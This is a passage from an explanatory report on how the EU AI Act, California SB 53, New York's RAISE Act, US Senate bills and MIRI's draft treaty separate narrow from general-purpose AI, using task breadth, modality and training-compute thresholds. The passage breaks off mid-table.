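# How laws and treaties separate narrow from general-purpose AI: task breadth, modality, training and compute

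## What the line between narrow and general AI decides, and which texts draw it

Most laws and draft treaties on powerful artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to general systems, which can do many different kinds of work. They leave narrow systems, which do one task or a small group of related tasks, to other rules or to none. A developer of a general system may have to publish safety reports or hand the model over for government testing. The strictest proposals would ban the developer from building the model at all.

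Two hypothetical models show why the line is hard to draw. Each took 2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. One only transcribes recorded speech, while the other runs a chatbot that drafts contracts, finds faults in software, translates, and answers questions about chemistry. Legislators who worry about general systems want to regulate the chatbot's model and have no particular interest in the transcription model. But a rule based only on the number of training operations would treat the two alike, and so would a rule based only on whether a model outputs text.

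### The basic terms

A model is a large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input into an output. A system is the thing people use, with a model inside it. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with a screen, a search tool and filters. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, says the general-purpose model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems".

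The distinction between models and systems matters because a narrow system can contain a general model. An app that writes letters to landlords and refuses every other request is a narrow product, yet it may run on the same model as a chatbot. Rules on models apply to the company that trained the model and mostly not to the company that built the app. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that a business that buys an ordinary AI application does not automatically take on a developer's duties in New York. Some drafters blur the two terms. In a 2025 US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, an "AI system" can be a model, a program or a tool.

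Task breadth is the number of kinds of task that a system can do competently. The transcriber has a breadth of one. If it also identifies the language and translates what it hears, its breadth could be one or three, depending on what one judges to be a separate task.

Modality is the kind of data a model takes in or puts out. The transcriber takes in speech and puts out text, while a model for designing proteins might take in and put out amino acid sequences.

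A model's training objective is the quantity that developers adjust the model to improve. For the model behind a chatbot, this is at first accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. For a transcription model, it can be accuracy in predicting the next word of a transcript, given the recording, which is nearly the same objective applied to different data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second would need about 32 years to perform 10^24, and a thousand such chips would need about twelve days. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says that training a model with one billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) on a large dataset typically takes 10^23 FLOP.

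Legislators use these features to define their own terms. The EU defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that has significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. California defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks, and a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The proposed bans concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability, though each ban defines it differently.

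### Seven texts and their legal force

Three of the texts that draw or would draw the line are enacted laws. The others are a set of official guidelines, two proposals in the US Congress and a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI.

| Text | Date | Legal force in December 2026 | What the definition triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
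| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose AI models | In force 1 August 2024; model duties apply from 2 August 2025 | Binding, with fines available since 2 August 2026 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; risk assessment, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk |
| European Commission guidelines | July 2025 | Not binding | The Commission's own view of whether a model is general-purpose |
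| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Transparency and incident reports; a public safety framework from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026 | Enacted, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports, and registration for large developers |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Bill in committee | Compulsory federal testing programme; no release without taking part |
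| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Introduced 23 and 24 September 2026 | Bills in committee | A pause on advanced AI development; a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| MIRI agreement | November 2025 | Draft without legal force | Monitoring, approval or prohibition of training runs; limits on research |

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left its definition of a general-purpose AI model unchanged. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. Its articles, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), change the meaning of "safety component" and add definitions for smaller companies. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed many of the duties for "high-risk" systems, but did not change the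 timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

Those high-risk duties can also apply to narrow AI, because they depend on what a system is for. A program that only sorts job applications can fall under them from 2 December 2027, and AI inside a medical device from 2 August 2028. So in the EU, the line between narrow and general AI often determines which set of rules applies. Under the amendment, it also helps determine who supervises a system. Where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office now has sole charge of that system, with exceptions for regulated products, law enforcement and some other fields.

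The European Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on its July 2025 guidelines, though it acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer is free to read the Act differently, but may end up defending that reading in court.

In the United States, the enacted law is state law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes to it. The final version takes key definitions and thresholds from California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so a model that counts as a frontier model in one state should count as one in the other. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York but 15 days in California. New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, with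 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027. Mondaq also notes the tension between these state laws and the Trump administration's wish for one federal law in place of many state ones.

Neither federal proposal has got far. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act a year later, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it as still in committee in November 2026. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report that ran as Los Angeles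 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The MIRI agreement is even further from being law. It is a proposed treaty between the United States and China that other countries would join later, and MIRI's *Summary* presents it as an example of what such a treaty could contain. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt it without preparation.

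### What a mistake costs

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems its drafters did not mean to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses ones they did mean to regulate. A rule that covers every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP is over-inclusive if that includes the transcriber, and under-inclusive if a developer trains an equally capable chatbot with slightly less.

Moving a single threshold up or down reduces one error but increases the other. Adding conditions changes that tradeoff. California's drafters require both generality and a large amount of compute, so the transcriber is excluded however many operations its developer uses, but so is a dangerous model with a narrow purpose. Where drafters join conditions with "or" instead of "and", each new condition broadens the definition.

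How much either error matters depends on what the law requires for the systems it covers. If a company in California wrongly concludes that its transcriber is a frontier model, the statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires it to publish, among other things, the model's release date, supported languages and output modalities, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Most of this is probably in the product documentation already. If the company and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must also write and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. That is more work, though the assessment should be short for a transcriber. The mistake results in extra paperwork, and the consequences are similar in the EU for a general-purpose model without systemic risk.

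Under a disclosure law, the opposite mistake leaves the government without a report it should have had. California's legislators knowingly accepted some of these gaps. They wrote in the statute (AGORA's copy) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require further legislation. Until then, they only encourage developers to report incidents with such models.

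Being covered would have heavier consequences under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Its only test is whether a system's compute exceeds 10^26 operations, so it would cover a narrow system of that size. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, provide the system's code, training data and weights (its parameters). The penalty for releasing the system without complying would be at least $1 million a day, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A developer whose narrow system was covered by accident would face delay and the exposure of trade secrets.

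Under a ban, misclassifying an AI system can deprive patients of a medicine. The Sanders-Casar proposal combines a permanent prohibition with a pause based on compute. As The Standard describes the House bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Developers of a drug-design model that needed slightly more compute than that would have to stop for a period nobody could state in advance, and patients would get the drug late or never. Continuing would be legally reckless, and individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. For companies, the sponsors promise "the corporate death penalty" in their press release, which Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

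The sponsors consider missing a system worse, because the forbidden system then exists. MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. For a reader who accepts this, one missed system outweighs a great many delayed medicines, and it makes sense to set the threshold low and then grant permissions. The MIRI agreement does this by prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure at which California asks for a report, and letting the treaty's technical body authorise specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". A reader who doubts the premise will see a ban on useful work, with only the possibility of a permit. Better measurement would narrow this disagreement only a little, since much of it is about how likely the catastrophe is.

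An error under the treaty could also have consequences beyond the developer. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, MIRI's draft would let signatories impose sanctions and, in the extreme case, carry out targeted cyber or military operations. They would have to exhaust the alternatives first, except in emergencies, and the treaty's governing council would review any use of force. Even with these limits, mistaking a narrow project for a forbidden one would be much more serious under the treaty than under California law.

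At 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the transcriber and the chatbot both meet the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model, which combines compute above 10^23 FLOP with the ability to generate language or certain other outputs. The transcriber can still be exempt, because the guidelines allow an exception for models that lack significant generality. Both models would be too small for the California and New York laws to cover. The MIRI agreement would prohibit both, and the transcriber's developer would have to apply for special authorisation without a medical or safety purpose to support the application.

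No drafter expects the line to stay right for good, so it also matters who may change it. The EU allows changes case by case. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP should not be classed as a systemic-risk model, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as one. In California the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria all favour a numerical threshold over a judgement about generality. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. The two bans would allow faster changes. Under one, the secretary of the new department would adjust the compute threshold every year. Under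 MIRI's, the head of the technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

### Narrow AI as the remainder

Most of these texts define general systems and treat whatever remains as narrow AI. This helps developers of plainly narrow products. In California, for example, the developer of a transcriber does not have to prove that it is narrow, because it is not a foundation model and the statute's duties do not apply to it. Developers of systems near the line have more difficulty because they must work out how much breadth is too much from a definition of general systems.

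The MIRI agreement comes closer to treating narrowness as a category of its own, since it expressly permits research on narrow applications. But it identifies them by example, listing medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Scientific discovery is harder to picture as a narrow use than medical diagnosis, because a system that could make discoveries across the sciences would be among the most general ever built.

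## Task breadth: what counts as a wide range of tasks

Legal definitions based on task breadth all depend on how finely one divides work into tasks. Scientific discovery, for example, can count as one task or hundreds. Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of a variety of downstream systems or applications. The Act does not define these phrases.

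### The wording in the EU, California and New York

"Significant" implies a scale, but the Act gives no units or cut-off. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* treats generality as continuous, so any threshold for "general enough" is ultimately arbitrary. "Significant generality" also may not add anything to "a wide range of distinct tasks". A lawyer could distinguish them by reading "range" as the number of tasks and "generality" as how evenly those tasks are spread across fields. On that reading, a model with two hundred skills, all in accounting, would have range but not generality.

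The Act's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, give this reading little support. Under recital 98, the same facts establish both properties: at least a billion parameters, and training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Recital 97 calls generality and competence the "key functional characteristics" of these models, which suggests testing what a model can do. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats generality and competent range as the core of the definition and measures them together.

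The word "competently" excludes models that can attempt many tasks but do them badly. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program, which could in theory finish a complex report but would do it badly. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in commentaries published by Aspen Digital, point out that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't explain how competent a model has to be. They also question the assumption that only competent models need regulating, since incompetence is often the reason for regulating people. A model that advises on medicine, law and engineering might fall outside the definition because its advice is poor.

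The condition about downstream systems hardly separates narrow models from general ones, because even a speech transcription model can be built into phones, court software, hearing aids and cars. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about image classifiers, which do one task but can serve many parts of the economy.

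California's SB 53 uses similar wording but sets a lower bar. A foundation model must be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks", according to AGORA's copy of the statute. It need not perform any of them competently yet, so a model that becomes useful only after further training can qualify. The model must also be trained on broad data and designed for generality of output. These two conditions exclude most narrow models that a developer could adapt to new uses.

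The breadth wording matters less in California than in the EU. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the amendments that narrowed the bill. As a result, "wide range" matters only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the phrase causes problems, the state has no routine way to fix it, because the Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "foundation model".

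New York's original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final RAISE Act borrows California's key definitions, so the two states should face the same question about what counts as a wide range of tasks.

### How the EU arrived at its definition

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no category for general AI. It classified systems by intended purpose, which worked for a program that screens job applicants but left it unclear where a model with no particular purpose belonged. Whether duties applied to a transcription program would have depended on what its provider sold it for.

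The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then added the term "general purpose AI system". Its December 2022 text, which Uuk and colleagues reproduce, defined this as a system that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition". It also listed pattern detection, question answering and translation. Since speech recognition is on the list, the transcriber would have counted as a general-purpose system.

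Uuk and colleagues thought the Council's wording might cover even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They also cite a 2022 survey of EU start-ups in which 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13% were unsure. Some of those systems may well have been broad, but a category does little to single out unusual systems if nearly half of the start-ups surveyed place themselves in it.

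OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In 2023 the European Parliament proposed public disclosures for all "foundation models", whatever their level of risk. Lenhart and colleagues describe Parliament's definition as similar to the one in the final Act. Parliament's definition would probably have excluded a model that could only transcribe.

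In the closing negotiations, the Council favoured a code of conduct because it feared that regulation would hold back European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed on tiered duties. They kept the Council's phrase "general purpose" but, like Parliament, placed the main duties on models. They also dropped the list of functions and the test of what the provider intends.

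| Text | What it covered | A model that only transcribes speech |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Systems, sorted by intended purpose | No general category; duties depend on its use |
| Council text, December 2022 | Systems intended for "generally applicable functions" | Covered, because speech recognition is a listed function |
| Parliament's text, 2023 | Foundation models | Probably not covered |
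| Final Act, 2024 | Models with significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks | Not covered, for lack of range |

The final version handles the transcriber better than the Council's did. But it drops the list that providers could check their products against, so they now have to judge for themselves how many tasks a model can do.

### Counting the tasks of a coding model

None of the texts defines "task". This matters little for a model that transcribes speech, because almost any way of counting its tasks gives a small number, but it matters much more for a model with one broad skill.

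The developer of a model that takes instructions in English and returns only computer code could say that it does one task, writing code. A software manager might count at least six: writing new programs, finding faults, repairing them, writing tests, making slow programs faster, and translating programs between languages. If the model knows 20 programming languages, translation alone contains 380 tasks, because each language can be translated into 19 others. Someone who counts by what the finished program does, such as running a payroll, simulating weather or breaking into a network, will get thousands.

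An official list of tasks would settle the count, but its writers would first have to decide what counts as one task. Uuk and colleagues discuss a 2022 proposal by Nicolas Moës to call a system general-purpose if it could foreseeably carry out, for example, ten or more tasks on an EU list. No such list existed, so they looked at substitutes. O*NET, a United States database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and a shorter list of 300 work activities. A model that could do 1% of the entries on each list would be credited with about 195 tasks on the first and three on the second. With a threshold of ten, it would be general-purpose by the first list and narrow by the second.

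The longer list also contains near-duplicates, such as O*NET's separate entries for recommending economic policies and advising on them. A shorter list avoids this, but its entries can be so abstract that people disagree about whether a model can do them. Burden and colleagues observe that the definitions of "task" and "wide range" have to be chosen together, since a regulator can get the same result with a few broad tasks or many specific ones. "Wide range" therefore has no definite meaning until someone defines what counts as one task.

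Theorem proving is also hard to classify as one task or many. A model that writes proofs in a formal language does one thing in the sense that every output is a chain of permitted steps, but the theorems can come from geometry, number theory or chip design. Varied inputs alone don't show that a model performs many tasks, because a chess program can be given more positions than anyone could list, and nobody would count each position as a task.

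One better test counts two jobs as separate tasks if a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Writing a payroll program and writing a hotel booking program would mostly count as one task, while writing a program and judging whether a contract is fair would count as two. The coding model would then have perhaps a handful of tasks, and so might the theorem prover. But the count depends on how developers build models at the time. If they find that training on code also makes models better at legal reasoning, programming and judging contracts would start to count as one task, even though the work itself is the same as before.

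Assessors must also decide whether a coding model gets credit for what its programs do. The model cannot analyse a hospital's waiting times itself, but it can write a program that does. If the developer connects it to a tool that runs the code, a user can ask about waiting times and get an answer. The model could plausibly fail a test of breadth without the tool and pass with it. Burden and colleagues note that such tools can greatly extend what a model can do, and advise policymakers to decide which ones a model may use during an assessment.

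In the EU, the coding model's developer should probably expect to be covered. The Commission's indicative test already suggests that large models that generate text are general-purpose. The Commission also wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the guidelines, that a model can be general-purpose even if its developer made it especially good at one task or at several tasks in one domain. This reasoning fits a coding model that began as a general language model and kept most of its other abilities. It is less convincing for one that can only write code, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

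### Attempts to measure breadth

To avoid counting tasks, Gutierrez and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a system is general-purpose if it can do, or adapt to, a variety of separate tasks, including some its developers never deliberately trained it to do. They reasoned that developers train a fixed-purpose system for tasks chosen in advance, but find a general-purpose system's tasks after training it.

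This distinction made sense for the systems of 2022. GPT-3, for example, was trained only to predict text, and people then used it for translation and programming. A regulator would find the distinction harder to apply now, because it depends on knowing what the developer meant to train. A developer that deliberately trains a chatbot on a thousand kinds of request can say it intended all of them. The definition would still cover the chatbot if it can do anything beyond those requests, but the regulator would have to find the extra tasks and show that nobody trained the chatbot for them. Gutierrez and colleagues called the definition largely qualitative.

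Uuk and colleagues later set out four ways to decide whether a system is general. A regulator could count the tasks, test how well the system performs them, see how easily it learns new ones from few or no examples, or look for unplanned abilities that appear as models grow. Each has a weakness. Developers can stay just below a numerical limit or misstate their test results. Not every general system learns new tasks from a few examples. Unplanned abilities often come to light only after training, when somebody tries the right input, so failing to find any proves little. The four methods are more useful as a list of evidence to collect than as a rule.

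The Joint Research Centre study comes closer to a working test. Burden and colleagues start from 14 cognitive abilities and select four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They accept that a different selection could be defensible. Before any testing, they exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks through text, speech or examples, such as a transcription model.

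The remaining models answer questions from a bank of more than 16,000. A language model has already used written rubrics to rate how much of each ability each question demands. For example, to find a model's level in logical reasoning, the evaluators take the questions that demand at least as much logical reasoning as any other ability, and find the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time. They then either average the model's levels or count the domains in which it reaches a required level.

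The averages show how much depends on the cut-off:

| Model | Average level | Cut-off of 3.0 | Cut-off of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.61 | Not general | Not general |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | Not general | Not general |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | General | Not general |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | General | General |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | General | General |

Both cut-offs exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, although it belongs to the model family behind the first ChatGPT, the product that led EU legislators to write these rules. Burden and colleagues say that a cut-off of about 4.0 fits most people's intuitions and that it includes GPT-4o, but their average score for GPT-4o is slightly below it. A much smaller DeepSeek model passes. The smallest LLaMA model, with about a billion parameters, scores far below both cut-offs, even though recital 98 suggests treating models of that size as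 general.

These results suggest that the test measures ability more than breadth. GPT-3.5-Turbo could attempt nearly everything that GPT-4o could, but did most of it less well. "Competently" may require a measure of ability, but then a model's legal status depends mostly on that word, which the Commission has not explained. Burden and colleagues also found that the method of averaging made little difference, since the models they tested, all language models, had fairly even profiles. They have therefore not tried the test on a model with great strength in one domain and none in the others, which is the case where a regulator would most need help.

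The coding model would be such a case, or close to one. It would probably do well in logical reasoning and abstraction, but less well in verbal expression if it can return only code. It might pass a rule that required three of the four domains but would probably fail one that required all four. Burden and colleagues mention the three-domain rule as one possibility but leave all such thresholds to the authorities.

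A regulator could use this method today to produce evidence in a disputed case, but not as a quick screen. Someone would have to choose the cut-off and the permitted tools. Evaluators would also have to test people to express the levels in human terms, and a question that one person in 100,000 can answer would need an impractically large sample. The study proposes extrapolating from easier questions and recruiting experts for the hardest. The approach is meant to stay relevant for about two years.

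The most elaborate measure has a different purpose, which is to define artificial general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper's measure covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

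| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

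A perfect transcriber would earn 4% for speech recognition and little else, which is sensible. The scale handles the coding model less well, because programming is not among the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure cognitive abilities, not economically valuable know-how, so the model would earn points only for the reasoning, mathematics and reading that its coding requires. An AI that could replace a software company's engineers might therefore look narrow on this scale.

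The scale is also a poor guide to where the AI Act's cut-off should fall. GPT-4, which scores 27%, is plainly a general-purpose model under the Act, so a legal cut-off would have to be lower than that. But a model that earned full marks for seeing and hearing and could do nothing else would score 20%. Part of the score reflects the kinds of data a model can handle. Seeing and hearing account for ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, and AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* lists image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements.

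*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises taking a simple average of the domain scores, because strength in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. With a formula that penalises imbalance, GPT-5's score falls to about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% while unable to store any new memories, and they recommended publishing the score for each domain with the total.

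The choice of domains matters even more than the formula. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but keeps only five domains, four cognitive and one for sensing and movement. Its generality score is

G = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score),

with each domain scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A text model that reasons perfectly but cannot control a body could score no more than 0.5. So would a robot controller with excellent movement and no other ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out entirely, so the robot controller would get almost nothing from them. Neither choice is a mistake, but a law would have to make one of them.

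*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, gives the ten-domain approach high marks because its list is fixed in advance, so nobody can choose a favourable subset after seeing a system's results. The assessment notes that the approach tests coverage of domains and does not require a system to transfer its skills to unfamiliar conditions. It also criticises the definition for leaving open whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

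No 2026 scores have replaced the original ones, and in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to do better than GPT-5 without reaching 100%, but he did not test it. Anyone can grade a system by hand from the published descriptions, though different graders may reach different totals. This openness is useful for public debate, but a company facing a fine would contest every point, so a regulator would first have to appoint the graders and set the questions.

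### Bundles of narrow models

A definition based on what one model can do gives developers an incentive to divide the work among several. For example, a company could sell an app with 25 models, including a transcriber, a translator, a summariser and an image classifier. Each does one job, and the user picks from a menu. The app could handle much of an office's work, but none of its models has significant generality.

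In the EU, the company would have no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. Its app would not be a general-purpose AI system either, because the EU AI Act reserves that term for a system "based on a general-purpose AI model". The rules on high-risk uses could still apply to the app.

Gutierrez and colleagues accepted this result deliberately. Their definition excludes a voice assistant made of single-task models if it can do only the tasks its makers trained those models to do. A good argument for this exclusion is that general models worry regulators partly because nobody can list everything they will do, while the maker of the 25-model app can list its 25 functions and test each one. Matching a chatbot's range this way would also be laborious, since every new kind of request would need a new model.

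The argument weakens when one model's output becomes another's input. A model that searches the literature, one that proposes molecules and one that plans laboratory steps may each be narrow, but a chain of them can carry out a project that none could do alone. The number of possible chains also grows much faster than the number of models. If a language model processes the user's request and selects which models to call, it may be general, in which case the company is covered. If ordinary software selects them, the AI Act's definition probably doesn't cover the system.

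A regulator might reply that the bundle is one model. Burden and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "AI model", so the regulator could make this argument, at least where the developer trained the parts together or releases them as a single file. The argument is much weaker for models that different companies trained separately.

California's wording leaves more room for a bundle of models to count as one. SB 53 describes an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers outputs from its input, which could describe a bundle. The bundle would still have to meet the conditions on training data, design and compute. The compute total under the statute includes operations used for the original training run and for later modifications, but it is unclear whether the operations used for 25 separate models would be added together.

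### General skills under narrow names

Conversely, a developer could keep one general model and describe its ability narrowly, calling a chatbot a system for answering customers' questions or a coding model a tool for completing files. A language model can even be said, technically, to do a single task, continuing a text, with everything else it does an instance of that task.

Defenders of the AI Act answer that the test is what the model can do, however its developer markets it. The words "capable of" in Article 3(63) support them, as does the Commission's statement that the rules on general-purpose models apply regardless of a model's ultimate use. The article's phrase "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" perhaps offers less support than it seems to, since it may refer to the distribution channel rather than the sales description. Recital 97 says the ways of placing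 a model on the market include software libraries, programming interfaces, downloads and physical copies.

The game AI Dungeon shows why the capability test is needed. It used GPT-3 for a single purpose, fantasy role-playing. Uuk and colleagues recount that players found they could use the game for anything GPT-3 could do, given the right prompts. A rule based on the underlying model's capabilities would have captured this range of uses, which the game's description left out.

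The answer works when a model's description is false, but not when the dispute is over what counts as one task. A regulator and a developer can agree on everything a coding model can do and still disagree about whether that is one task or a thousand, and more testing will not settle the disagreement. To settle it, the Commission would need a published list of tasks or domains, or at least worked examples of borderline cases.

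Classifying a model by its range of tasks also requires knowing what it can do. The developer makes the first judgement, and may have tested only the uses it plans to sell. Uuk and colleagues note that developers and users may discover some abilities only when somebody gives the model a particular kind of input. A company could therefore classify its model as narrow in good faith and later learn from its customers that it is not. Under the Act's wording, the model would have been general-purpose all along, because the definition depends on the model's capability and not on the developer's knowledge of it.

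A developer's description of its model can count for more under California law than under EU law. California requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output", so evidence that the developer planned a narrow product is directly relevant. A developer that set out to build a coding model but ended up with a broader one could argue in California that the model falls outside the definition, but would not have that argument in the EU.

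## Modality: judging generality by what a model takes in and puts out

Developers can tell whether a model produces text, speech or pictures even when they cannot count the tasks it does. The European Commission relies on this in its July 2025 guidelines. It concluded that nobody could precisely list the tasks a general-purpose model must do, so it settled for a test that combines training compute with modality.

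### The Commission's test

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumably general-purpose if its provider estimates that training used more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and if it can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP or less is presumably not general-purpose. Code counts as text, so a model that writes only code meets the output condition.

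The Commission includes language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and in its view no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because their output is varied enough for people to use in many distinct tasks. The argument for including image and video generators is weaker, since a model that can draw anything may still have no skill other than drawing.

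Recital 99 of the AI Act partly supports the Commission's test. It gives text, audio, images and video as examples of what large generative models produce, but the Commission counts audio only if it contains speech. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that the earlier working paper referred to generating text or images. The final version also includes speech and video.

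The test creates only a presumption, and the Commission's *General FAQ* calls it "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model that meets both conditions falls outside the rules because it lacks significant generality or cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, and a model that fails the test falls under them because it has both qualities. The second exception could matter for small, efficient language models, such as one with 3.8 billion parameters that the Commission lists in an annex. Its developer used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly too little to meet the test. If the model could competently do a wide range of tasks, its provider would have the same duties as the provider of a larger one.

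Lawyers have read the structure of the test in more than one way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) presents breadth as a third condition, alongside compute and modality, so a speech transcription model would fail the test. Under the Commission's own wording, the model meets the test and has to rely on the exception, so its provider would be wise to keep evidence that it can only transcribe. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, expects the non-binding guidelines to serve as a de facto standard, so companies will probably follow their wording closely.

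The Commission does not seem to have revised the test in 2026. In April 2026, its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented the guidelines without mentioning a new version. A 30 July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But it describes the compute threshold from 2025, and the July date is probably a slip for the year before. The April date may refer to formal adoption, which the Commission planned to complete once it had translations into all EU languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

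Mayer Brown also summarises the modality condition as generating "language/images/audio", which is broader than the Commission's wording. A company that relied on the summary would wrongly conclude that a large model that generates instrumental music meets the test.

### Large models that the Commission leaves out

The guidelines describe eight kinds of model that fall outside the rules even though each took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

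| What the developer trained the model to do | Output that counts as a listed modality | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | Text | Yes |
| Read text aloud | Speech | Yes |
| Increase the resolution of images | Images | Yes |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | Yes |
| Generate music from prompts that include lyrics | Speech, in the form of sung lyrics | Yes |
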